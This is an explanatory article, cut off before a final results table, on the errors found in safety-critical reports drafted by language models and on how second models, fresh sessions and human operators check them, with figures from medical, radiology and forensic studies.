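# How safety-critical reports written by language models are checked

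## Machine-written safety reports and the errors in them

A safety-critical report is a document that people act on and in which an error can lead to injury, death or serious damage. Examples include a doctor's consultation note, which the next doctor uses to prescribe, and the report a shift engineer files after a machine has stopped. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write the first draft of many such documents. In medicine, products called ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Security teams and forensic researchers have also tried using language models to draft incident and evidence reports.

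A person, the operator, is still responsible for the finished report. The operator may be a clinician, a police officer or an engineer. Before the operator checks a draft, a second model can proofread it, or software can compare several drafts of the same report. The value of these checks depends on which errors the drafts contain and how often, and published figures on that differ widely.

### From source record to draft

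Software combines the source record (the log, transcript, images or data on which the report is based) with instructions, called the prompt, and feeds both to the model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the report is finished. The model generates a drug dose the same way as the rest of the text, and this process has no separate step that checks the dose against the record.

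Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model can write only two tokens after the word "pump", the correct "B" with a score of 2 and the wrong "A" with a score of 1. It writes "A" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.5 and 38% at 2. At a temperature of 0 it always writes the token with the highest score, so it never writes "A". But if the wrong token has the highest score, a temperature of 0 produces the error every time.

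In a May 2026 blog post, Cisco's Talos Incident Response team, which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, described giving raw notes to several models and getting back polished reports with significant inaccuracies and odd conclusions. The team traced most of the problems to the randomness in how models generate text. Given identical facts about a data breach, a model might recommend a password reset for the whole organisation in one run and a targeted reset in the next. When the team edited several sample reports in one session, content from one report also turned up in another, even after the team had deleted the first report's notes from the project. The team concluded that each prompt needs a fresh session.

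The prompt affects errors at least as much as the temperature does. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) kept GPT-4 at temperature 0 and varied the instructions. They counted omissions and "hallucinations" (statements without support in the source), and classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. One revised prompt asked for exact quantities and for every important symptom that the patient had denied. Over 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Having the model list the facts before it wrote the note seemed just as sensible, but it raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. These counts are small and the comparisons reuse the same transcripts, so some of the gain may be specific to those consultations.

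### Kinds of error

A report consists of claims, which are single checkable statements such as a time, a value, a cause or an action. A claim is invented if nothing in the source record supports it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example from notes written by commercial scribes. During a telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

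Language models seem prone to inventing causes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, Denecke and Paula (2025) ran Gemma-2, a model small enough to fit on a laptop, on Swiss hospital incident reports and told it to use only information from the text. They checked 100 results by hand and found that the model had identified the causes correctly for 84% of events and the contributing factors for 72%. For nine events, it listed contributing factors when the report had described none. For instance, it added the "lack of a double-check system" as a contributing factor to a report that a patient had received the wrong oxycodone product.

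An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because the reader has no sentence to check. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately reviewed possible omissions in 25 machine-written summaries of hospital stays. They agreed on at least one clinically important omission in 24 of the summaries.

Some errors come from misreading the source, so that a fact in the record is changed in the report. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gives the example of a patient whose moderate narrowing of the aortic valve became "severe" in the summary. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports tests of a scribe that works from video as well as sound. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and 36 of these errors were incorrect entries rather than omissions. For example, it recorded a drug strength of 145 mg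 as 160 mg and a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

A report contains an internal contradiction when two of its statements cannot both be true. This is the only kind of error that a reader can find from the report alone, though the reader may need other sources to tell which statement is right. Asgari and colleagues used a classification that has no category for internal contradictions. The closest category is "negation", where the note denies a clinically relevant fact, and it made up 30% of the hallucinations they found.

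Finally, the source record may be wrong. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged English and Spanish consultations in which the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. Two commercial scribes, tested in August 2025, reproduced 11 and 12 of them in their notes. In one scene, the clinician prescribed a painkiller every six hours and the interpreter said every four, but both notes correctly recorded six. The recording included the clinician's original English. A log with a faulty sensor reading usually doesn't also contain the correct value, so a report can match the log perfectly and still be false.

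### How often the errors occur

The most detailed count of errors comes from Asgari and colleagues. They ran 18 experiments with 25 primary-care consultations each, which produced 450 notes, and recruited 50 doctors to review them. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence and in both directions, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the note left out. The reviewers rated 44% of the hallucinations as major but only 17% of the omissions, so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is right per error, but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 hallucinations.

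The 1.47% also averages over good and bad prompts. One experiment, in which the model listed facts first, produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, which had its own note-writing product.

The best evidence on products in service in 2026 is the audit by Fox and colleagues. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and obtained 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 identified 13,678 possible errors in the notes and rated 5,898 of them important. A panel of two models, Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, reviewed those 5,898 and was told to reject every one it defensibly could. A third model decided when the two disagreed. The panel upheld 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one upheld error. The scribes had no patient records, and the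 figure falls to 24.8% if the invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented are excluded.

An error rate is hard to interpret without its unit. One note in three is closer to 1.47% of sentences than it seems. A note in the GPT-4 experiments had about 29 sentences, so if hallucinations fell on sentences independently, roughly a third of those notes would contain one, and fewer would if hallucinations cluster. Fox and colleagues also count omissions, so this comparison does not show that the old and new models are equally accurate.

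The figure of one note in three also depends on the standard used to judge errors. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else, the share of candidate errors that the reviewing model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings drawn at random, but also judged that all nine important candidates in the sample that the panel had rejected were genuine. One note in three therefore looks more like a lower bound than a middle estimate.

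There is less evidence outside medicine. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had Gemini, Llama and Qwen each write a report on the contents of a phone, using a public test dataset. They then checked every claim against evidence that people had already reviewed. Each report included all 27 facts it should have, but 128 of the 547 claims (23.4%) were unsupported or contradicted by the evidence. As a stress test, they also used a second phone whose records justified no findings. The models still made 65 claims about it, of which 38 were unsupported and one was contradicted by the evidence.

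Buyers do not reliably screen out such errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 vendors of AI scribes. Each product had processed two simulated consultations. By the audit's count, nine of the approved products invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health.

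People also make mistakes in notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note, and argue that their best prompts did better. But in a comparison by Ashok Reddy and colleagues, reported by HealthDay (April 2026), raters who did not know who or what had written each note scored the human ones higher in all five test cases. The widest gap was 43.8 to 20.3 out of 50. These scores measured overall quality, not the number of false statements.

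The Cisco team's experience suggests why a report's quality is a poor guide to its accuracy. The team put a largely machine-written report through its normal quality process without telling the reviewers. The peer reviewer, the editor and the manager all praised it, and the team expected to halve its drafting time. But the report summarised a tabletop exercise, which is a discussion of a fictitious cyberattack. The team chose that type of report partly because its author can check it at a glance. They noted that forensic reports are full of timestamps and file paths that are difficult to verify by hand. Cisco published no count of factual errors.

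### Measuring a check

A check puts flags on claims that it suspects. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a check produces these invented counts:

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of correct claims that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 65, or 25%. It is low because errors are rare, so even a check with high specificity raises mostly false alarms.

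Omissions fit this table badly because a missing fact is not a claim, so somebody first has to list what the report should have contained. The measured positive predictive value also depends on the rule for what counts as an error. In *OmitEHR*, software that searches for omissions proposed 250 candidates. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of them (28.4%), and at least one clinician confirmed 141 (56.4%), so the value roughly doubles if one clinician's confirmation is enough. The clinicians reviewed only the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary, so sensitivity cannot be calculated from these figures.

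Published results often omit counts that readers need. The Cisco team also wrote a prompt for proofreading finished reports. It was good at finding misspellings, but it missed real grammar errors and reported nonexistent ones, and repeated runs on the same draft flagged different problems. Cisco gives a success rate below 50% without defining success, so the figure can't be treated as sensitivity (the share of real errors found) or positive predictive value (the share of reported errors that were real).

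### An invented example: the cooling-pump trip

The following incident and report are invented. A chemical plant runs cooling pumps A and B and keeps pump C on standby. One night pump B trips, that is, it shuts itself down. The control system logs events in UTC, and local time is one hour ahead. A language model writes a one-page report from the log:

> **Summary.** Cooling pump A tripped at 01:42 local time. Standby pump C started within a minute and production continued.
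>
> **Timeline (local time).** 01:42: pump B trips on low flow. 01:43: pump C starts. 01:50: the shift engineer phones the maintenance contractor. 01:55: the bearing temperature of pump B reads 61 °C.
>
> **Assessment.** The bearing temperature is normal. The pump can restart after a routine check.

The report contains five errors:

1. The summary names pump A and the timeline pump B. The log has pump B.
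2. The phone call never happened. The log has no entry for it.
3. The report leaves out a valve alarm. At 01:39 UTC the log shows that the outlet valve of pump B had partly closed, which would explain the low flow.
4. The model has read UTC as local time, so every time in the report is an hour too early. It does this in every generation, and a second draft would have the same wrong times.
5. The log does contain a reading of 61 °C, but the sensor had come loose and the bearing was at 88 °C. Nothing in the source record reveals this, and the advice to restart rests on it.

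In a typical pipeline, the automatic checks come first. Software may generate a second version of the report and compare the two, and then a proofreading model lists suspected errors in the draft. Some pipelines also let the checking model rewrite the text. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) runs its validator in a loop, so that each pass can correct the one before. The operator checks the report last, against the source record if time allows, and has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

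## Proofreading by a second model

A proofreading model lists suspected errors without rewriting the draft, so the operator decides what to change. The approach became well known in 2024, when OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to critique code from ChatGPT. General-purpose models working from a written prompt have since replaced CriticGPT.

Most measurements of proofreading come from radiology. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what the scan shows, and an impression, which gives the diagnosis. The two should agree, so a model can look for errors without seeing the scan. The results apply only partly to machine-written reports, because radiologists wrote most of the reports in these studies and many of their errors are slips in typing, dictation or the use of templates. Language models rarely misspell words but do invent findings, and an invented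 finding may agree with the rest of the report, so a model that checks only the text could miss it.

### The steps of a proofreading pass

A complete pass has five steps, which can share one prompt or have a prompt each:

1. The model splits the draft into claims. The sentence "Pump B tripped on low flow at 01:42" makes at least three: which pump stopped, why and when. A model that checks whole sentences can pass one in which two claims are true and one is false.
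2. It compares the claims with one another and looks for pairs that cannot both be true.
3. It compares each claim with the source record and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found.
4. It goes through the source record and looks for important entries that the draft leaves out. The prompt has to define "important", for example as every alarm in the hour before the stop.
5. It returns each suspected error with its location, the reason for the suspicion and a severity.

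Only steps 3 and 4 require the source record. A model can do the other steps with the draft alone, although it can also use general knowledge to flag an implausible claim, such as a bearing temperature of 6,100 °C.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, wrote a detailed prompt for a text-only check. The prompt instructed the model to go through the report sentence by sentence, check anatomical sites and medical terms, and look for five types of error, with worked examples. It also forbade any change to the report itself. The model returned its analysis, the faulty fragment and a proposed correction. A radiologist judged that 95% of DeepSeek-R1's corrections and 91% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were right.

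The pump-trip report from the previous section contains five errors, and most of them are invisible without the log:

| Error | With the draft alone | With the draft and the log |
|---|---|---|
| Summary names pump A instead of B | Contradiction visible, correct pump unknown | Found: the log names pump B |
| Invented phone call | Not visible | Flagged: no supporting entry |
| Omitted valve alarm | Not visible | Found if step 4 covers alarms |
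| All times an hour too early | Not visible | Found only if the model converts UTC |
| False reading from a loose sensor | Not visible | Not visible |

The second model, given only the draft, might report that the pump that tripped is pump A in the first sentence of the summary but pump B in the timeline. It might rate the severity as high because a crew could open the wrong pump.

The phone call's verdict of "not found" does not mean "false", because a control-system log would not record a phone call even if it happened. The operator has to ask the shift engineer whether the call took place.

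The time error is easy to miss even with the log. The log records the trip at 01:42 UTC, but the draft gives 01:42 local time, so a model that only matches the digits marks the claim as supported. The prompt should name both time zones and ask the model to convert between them. A model that misread the time zone while writing may also misread it while proofreading, which is one reason to consider using a different model.

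Only evidence from outside the log, such as a measurement at the pump, can expose the false sensor reading.

### Planted errors

To find out which errors a model notices, researchers often plant them. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four faulty copies of each of 256 hospital reports, with a different type of error in each copy. That gave 1,024 test reports. They asked two models whether each report contained an error and, if so, of which type. One model was GPT-4.1. The other was Llama 3.3 70B, which a hospital can run on its own computers. GPT-4.1 reported an error in 66.5% of the test reports and Llama in 54.0%. The rates below combine their results for CT, MRI and X-ray reports:

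| Type of error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong anatomical location | Lesion in the left frontal lobe instead of the right | 68% | 52% |
| Physiologically impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Inconsistent diagnosis | Cancer "progressive" instead of "stable" | 79% | 67% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | Urgent scan after normal findings | 78% | 66% |

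GPT-4.1's detection rate for impossible findings ranged from 33.7% in MRI reports to 47.9% in X-ray reports. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues point out that any radiologist would recognise such findings at once. The rate may be low because an impossible finding, unlike an inconsistent diagnosis, does not contradict another sentence in the report. Detecting metal calcifications, for example, requires outside knowledge that the body does not form them.

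GPT-4.1 detected wrong locations in 81.7% of CT reports but only 49.0% of MRI reports. The same reasoning may explain part of this gap, because if a report mentions a lesion once and puts it on the wrong side, nobody can find the error from the text. The researchers themselves suggest that CT reports use more standardised wording.

These rates may overstate how well the models detect errors. Every test report contained an error, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the researchers reported no false-alarm rate. A model can also answer "yes" correctly for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 both reported an error and named its type correctly in only 48.2% of the reports. When it reported an error in an MRI report with an impossible finding, it chose the right type 25.7% of the time, about as often as a random choice among four types would. It may still have identified the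 right sentence in some of these reports and misclassified the error, since "metal calcifications" could pass for a wording mistake. The researchers used a basic prompt without examples, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models could score higher.

An older experiment gave much higher rates. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) planted 397 errors in 100 reports, and GPT-4o found 88% of them. Across the four models tested, detection was highest for numerical errors (88%) and lowest for errors of interpretation (70%). The prompt listed the types of error to look for, and a typical report contained four errors. The team also ran the four models on 20 correct reports and counted one false alarm in the 80 checks. They did not count suggestions for improvement, such as giving a measurement in additional planes, though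 an operator would still have to read these.

Examples in the prompt can change the result more than the choice of model does. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of them with planted errors. Without examples it found 39 of the 64 errors, and with six example reports in the prompt it found 54. Nearly all the gain came from a few types:

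| Type of error | Without examples | With six examples |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Insertion of wrong words | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Spelling | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Left-right and similar confusions | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Other, such as wrong units or dates | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The counts are too small for firm conclusions about any one type, but the jump for omissions is plausible. An omission here is something that the findings describe but the impression leaves out. Convention determines how much a radiologist may leave out, and examples convey a convention better than a definition does. The same examples hardly helped Grok 3, which found 34 errors without them and 36 with them.

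Another way to teach a model the task is fine-tuning, which is additional training on examples of it. Yifan Peng of Weill Cornell Medicine and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on pairs of correct and faulty chest X-ray reports, most of them synthetic reports from GPT-4. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes the work in an article, RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*. The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

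F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

Fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 0.538 to 0.780, above GPT-4's 0.683. But the errors in the test came from the same process as those in the training data, so the score partly measures how well the model learned that process. Adding one or four examples to the prompt did not improve the fine-tuned model further.

### Errors from everyday work

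Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore used their hospital's record of corrections to collect 1,363 reports with 1,551 errors that radiologists had made in routine work. They left out any report whose error they could verify only by looking at the scan again. Of the eight models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 did best, finding 89% of the errors in the main test set. GPT-4 found 65%. Both models were best at finding wrong locations (96% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85% for GPT-4) and worst at finding erroneous additions (81% and 52%).

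A later test compared DeepSeek-R1 with human readers on 100 further faulty reports and 100 correct ones. The model found 100 of 120 errors (83%), while junior radiologists averaged 80% and senior radiologists 78%. Its false-positive rate was 3%. It found 91% of the clinically insignificant errors but only 80% of the significant ones.

Two features of the study favour DeepSeek-R1. First, Zhou and colleagues used it to search the reports for errors that their first annotator might have overlooked. A senior radiologist made the final decision on each suggestion, but errors that the model flagged were still more likely to enter the reference list than errors it missed. Second, Zhou and colleagues refined their prompt on 100 reports from the main test set.

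Additions were a weak point in the smaller comparison too, where DeepSeek-R1 found 10 of 19. Shen and colleagues saw the same weakness with insertions, where the model found only 4 of 8 even when given examples. The samples are small, but the results matter for machine-written reports because an invented claim is an addition.

The largest study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had the best results. Two senior radiologists labelled 95,582 routine reports from a Chinese hospital and found at least one error in 4.6% of them. The team tried five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 of the reports, then ran the most accurate one, Alibaba's Qwen3, on all of them. Qwen3 flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct.

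The proofreading model did almost perfectly on misspellings, wrong units and misnumbered findings. It did worst on contradictions between findings and impression. It found 93% of them, but only 75% of the errors it labelled as contradictions were contradictions. In the study by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, contradictions were among the easiest errors to find. That test contained no misspellings or misnumbered findings, so how easy a type of error looks depends partly on which other types are in the test.

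Two findings are reasons to wait for a second team to repeat Wang's result. Before the two radiologists discussed their disagreements, the sets of reports they had each called faulty overlapped by 79%. Measured in the same way, Qwen3's flags overlapped with the radiologists' final consensus by 94%, so the model agreed with the pair better than they had agreed with each other. This can happen if most disagreements were oversights that discussion corrected. But in the trial on 10,000 reports, Qwen3's accuracy was only 0.96, compared with 0.99 on the full collection. When 4.6% of reports contain errors, a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of about 0.95.

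Wang and colleagues also gave 300 faulty reports to three radiologists with three to ten years of experience. Qwen3 found and correctly classified 320 of the 335 errors, compared with 223 for the best radiologist. Neither the radiologists nor the model had the scans, so the comparison tested proofreading, not whether the reports described the patients correctly.

### Checks against a source

Better evidence on checks against a source comes from outside medicine. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, sorted errors by the evidence that exposes them: general knowledge, a source text, the answer itself or the instructions. They drew on six existing datasets for 9,852 items in which earlier researchers had marked or planted errors. Most of the items were answers from language models. They ran OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and five "decision models" on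 every item. Decision models return only a fixed label and a probability.

The models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. gpt-6-sol reached 83% for claims that conflict with a source or lack support in it, and 82% for each of the two kinds of factual error. It scored lower for violated instructions (79%) and for contradictions within one text (77%). Each type of error came from different datasets, so the gaps may reflect the material as much as the error type. Even so, the score on contradictions suggests that the near-perfect results on short, standardised radiology reports may not carry over to longer documents.

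Three models each scored about 82.6% on the comparison with a source, but their errors were very different. gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9% of the faulty answers but flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. A decision model labelled pplx missed 31.5% of the faulty answers but flagged only 3.2% of the sound ones. The third, jev, missed 20.6% of the faulty answers and flagged 14.4% of the sound ones. An operator can't tell from a single score whether to expect many false alarms or many missed errors.

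A proofreading model can also output a confidence level for each flag, which might help an operator decide what to read first. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this helps only moderately. gpt-6-sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts and to 69% of its wrong ones. The team also used confidence to decide which items to pass from one decision model to another. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points for factual errors and the comparison with a source, but brought no gain for contradictions.

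### False alarms

A short formula shows how strongly rare errors lower a check's positive predictive value. Let *p* be the share of reports that contain an error. Out of *N* reports, the check correctly flags sensitivity × *p* × *N* and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) × *N*. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

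*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why proofreading models raise so many false alarms in practice. Suppose 1% of reports contain an error and the check has a specificity of 90%, meaning it wrongly flags 10% of correct reports. Out of 1,000 reports, a check that finds all 10 with errors also flags 99 of the 990 correct ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged reports that contain an error, is therefore 9%. The paper also cites an earlier test on 10,000 real reports in which GPT-4 had a positive predictive value of only 6%.

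For a check with a sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives these values:

| Share of reports with an error | PPV at 90% specificity | PPV at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 30% | 79% | 97% |

A test set in which half the reports are faulty can make a model's flags look more reliable than they are in practice. In the emergency study, 91.5% of DeepSeek-R1's flags on such a set were correct when its prompt included six examples. Shen and colleagues then ran it with examples on 800 real reports that no senior colleague had yet reviewed. It flagged 207, and 117 of those flags (56.5%) were correct. The researchers considered 17 of the 90 false alarms useful anyway, for instance because they prompted a clearer impression.

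Kim and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by dividing the work into three passes:

1. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, extracts the findings and the impression. It removes headers, patient history and technical notes, and merges later additions into the text.
2. o3, a larger model that reasons at length before it answers, lists possible errors in the extracted text.
3. In a separate prompt, o3 re-examines these candidates and drops those that are acceptable in context.

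They compared this pipeline with two simpler versions on 1,000 reports from an American hospital database, choosing only reports that the database did not mark as erroneous:

| Version | Flagged reports | Confirmed errors | PPV | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for everything | 191 | 12 | 0.063 | $9.72 |
| Extraction, then one prompt | 164 | 13 | 0.079 | $6.85 |
| Three passes | 88 | 14 | 0.159 | $5.57 |

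Extraction prevented false alarms about material outside the two main sections, such as a date in a header that differed from one in the text. The three-pass version also avoided many misreadings of context. For example, one report described no masses in the pelvic cavity but cancer in the pelvic bones, and only the simpler versions flagged this as a contradiction.

It is less clear which pass produced the improvement. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the re-examination in pass 3, but they give 88 both as the number of candidates that entered this pass and as the number of reports flagged at the end. If both figures are right, pass 3 removed nothing, and the improvement came from giving detection its own prompt. The result also depends on the model. When the team replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini, the positive predictive value fell to 0.081.

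Most of the cost is the radiologist's time spent checking flagged reports. Kim and colleagues put this time at $4.74 a minute. At 30 seconds each, the 88 flagged reports cost about $209 to check, compared with $5.57 for running the models. The true cost may be higher, because the remaining false alarms take more thought. In a sample of 30, 16 were about wording that was clinically equivalent, and 13 were about discrepancies without enough support. Frequent false alarms can also lead readers to ignore later warnings.

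Five in six flags from the best version were still wrong, whereas nine in ten of Qwen3's were right. The studies on real reports differ too much for a direct comparison:

| Study | Model | Reports | PPV | Missed errors counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano and o3 | 1,000 finished reports | 0.16 | No |
| Peng's team (RSNA) | GPT-4 and fine-tuned Llama 3 | 55,339 chest reports | 0.50 to 0.82 | No |
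| Shen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 800 reports before review | 0.57 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 | 95,582 routine reports | 0.90 | Yes |

The results vary partly because the studies define errors differently. Kim and colleagues counted a flag as a false alarm if it marked a misspelling or if they could not confirm it from the scan. Wang and colleagues counted misspellings and misnumbered findings as errors, and Qwen3 was particularly good at finding them. The results also depend on who reviews the flags. In the study by Peng's team, two models flagged the same 606 reports, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of them. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 cases, and at least one did so in 163.

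Small differences in specificity also affect the positive predictive value. Wang and colleagues report a specificity of 0.99 and a positive predictive value of 90% for Qwen3. At their error rate, a specificity of exactly 0.99 would give a positive predictive value of about 83%, so Qwen3's specificity must have been about 0.995.

### Missed errors

Kim and colleagues had physicians and radiologists review only the flagged reports. They confirmed 14 errors, but the number that the pipeline missed is unknown. The same applies to the 606 reports from Peng's team. Shen and colleagues' error rate of 14.6% for emergency reports is the 117 correct flags divided by 800 reports, so the true rate could be higher.

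Reviewers could put an upper limit on the number of missed errors by reading a random sample of unflagged reports, but the sample would have to be large. Suppose they had read 300 of the 912 reports that the three-pass version did not flag and found no errors. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of the unflagged reports could still contain an error. That would be about nine reports, so the pipeline's sensitivity could be as low as 14 out of 23, or 61%.

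Whether missed errors or false alarms are the bigger problem depends on the error rate of the drafts. The rates that Liu and colleagues measured for comparisons with a source can illustrate this, although they come from general text. If 5% of 1,000 reports contained an error, the three models would produce these results:

| Model | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
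| gpt-6-sol | 47 | 3 | 274 | 15% |
| jev | 40 | 10 | 137 | 22% |
| pplx | 34 | 16 | 30 | 53% |

An operator who must check 274 false alarms to find 47 errors might reasonably prefer pplx. But machine-written clinical notes seem to contain errors far more often than that. Fox and colleagues found at least one error, counting omissions, in 31.3% of notes from commercial scribes. At that rate, and treating omissions like any other error, 60% of gpt-6-sol's flags would be correct, and it would miss about 18 faulty notes in 1,000. pplx's flags would be correct 91% of the time, but it would miss about 99 faulty notes.

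## Choosing the model that proofreads

The simplest way to proofread a machine-written report is to ask the model that wrote it, in the same conversation. The alternatives each remove something that the writer and its checker would otherwise share:

| Arrangement | What the reviewer receives | What it still shares with the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The whole writing conversation | Everything |
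| Second pass | The same conversation plus the first review | Everything, and now the earlier findings too |
| Fresh-session review | The draft, with or without the source record and instructions | The weights and the training data |
| Cross-model review | The same material as a fresh session | The source record and probably much of the training data |

A fresh session with the model that wrote the report contains none of the writing conversation, but it runs on the same weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. Any gap in the model's knowledge therefore remains. A fresh session could repeat the time-zone error in the pump-trip report, whereas a different model might avoid it.

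### Reviewing in the same conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether this label alone affects how well models correct errors. Tsui put the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", into either the user's turn or the model's turn and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

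blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with it in the user's turn)

A score of 0 means it makes no difference whether an error is labelled as the user's or the model's own, and a score of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. The average across 14 open-source models was 0.645. The models could correct many errors when the user seemed to have made them, but usually failed to correct the same errors in their own text.

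Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that contain few examples of self-correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models, which train on long chains of trial and correction, had little or no blind spot, so the average probably overstates the problem for current models.

A fresh session puts the draft into the user's turn, which should avoid the blind spot but may not help much with the errors that models actually make. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in the user's turn. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These were errors in mathematics and general facts. A proofreading model that can look up the right value in a log might do better.

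*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect, in which models rate their own work less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it. Models wrote patches, which are changes to a program meant to fix a bug, and rated whether the patches were correct. Automated tests then showed which patches worked. The team measured the accuracy of the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a working patch gets a higher rating than a faulty one. It was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn of the writing conversation and 0.89 in the same turn. Ratings rose most for faulty patches, and passing faulty work is the most harmful error a check can make. Unlike Tsui's blind spot, this bias persisted in reasoning models.

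In a related test on insecure patches, telling the model that it had written the patch changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. An operator who uses a fresh session therefore probably doesn't need to hide who wrote the report. Testing self-review on text the model didn't write is riskier. When Khullar and colleagues presented another source's patches in the conversation as the model's own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the test did not detect the problem.

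Researchers have also studied "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model revises its answer without outside information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that recent studies found the gains limited or unstable, and that some reported gains depended on knowing the right answers. For example, if researchers request a revision only when an answer is wrong, the model has no chance to spoil a correct one. An operator can't do this without knowing which answers are wrong. By contrast, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports large gains both with and without outside information, though they were steadier with it. This is another reason to give the reviewer of a safety-critical report the source record.

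### A direct comparison of the arrangements

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the only experiment here that compares all four arrangements. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each text, 150 in total: a wrong fact, a contradiction, an omission, something that would fail in practice and something that a reader could misunderstand.

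Four models reviewed the texts: Opus 4.6 itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some reviewers also received the instructions from which Opus had written the text. Song tested ten versions of the review three times on each text, for a total of 900 sessions. The analysis leaves out 14 failed sessions and one run of 30 self-reviews whose records Song could not verify.

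A program compared the reviewers' flags with the planted errors and produced these results:

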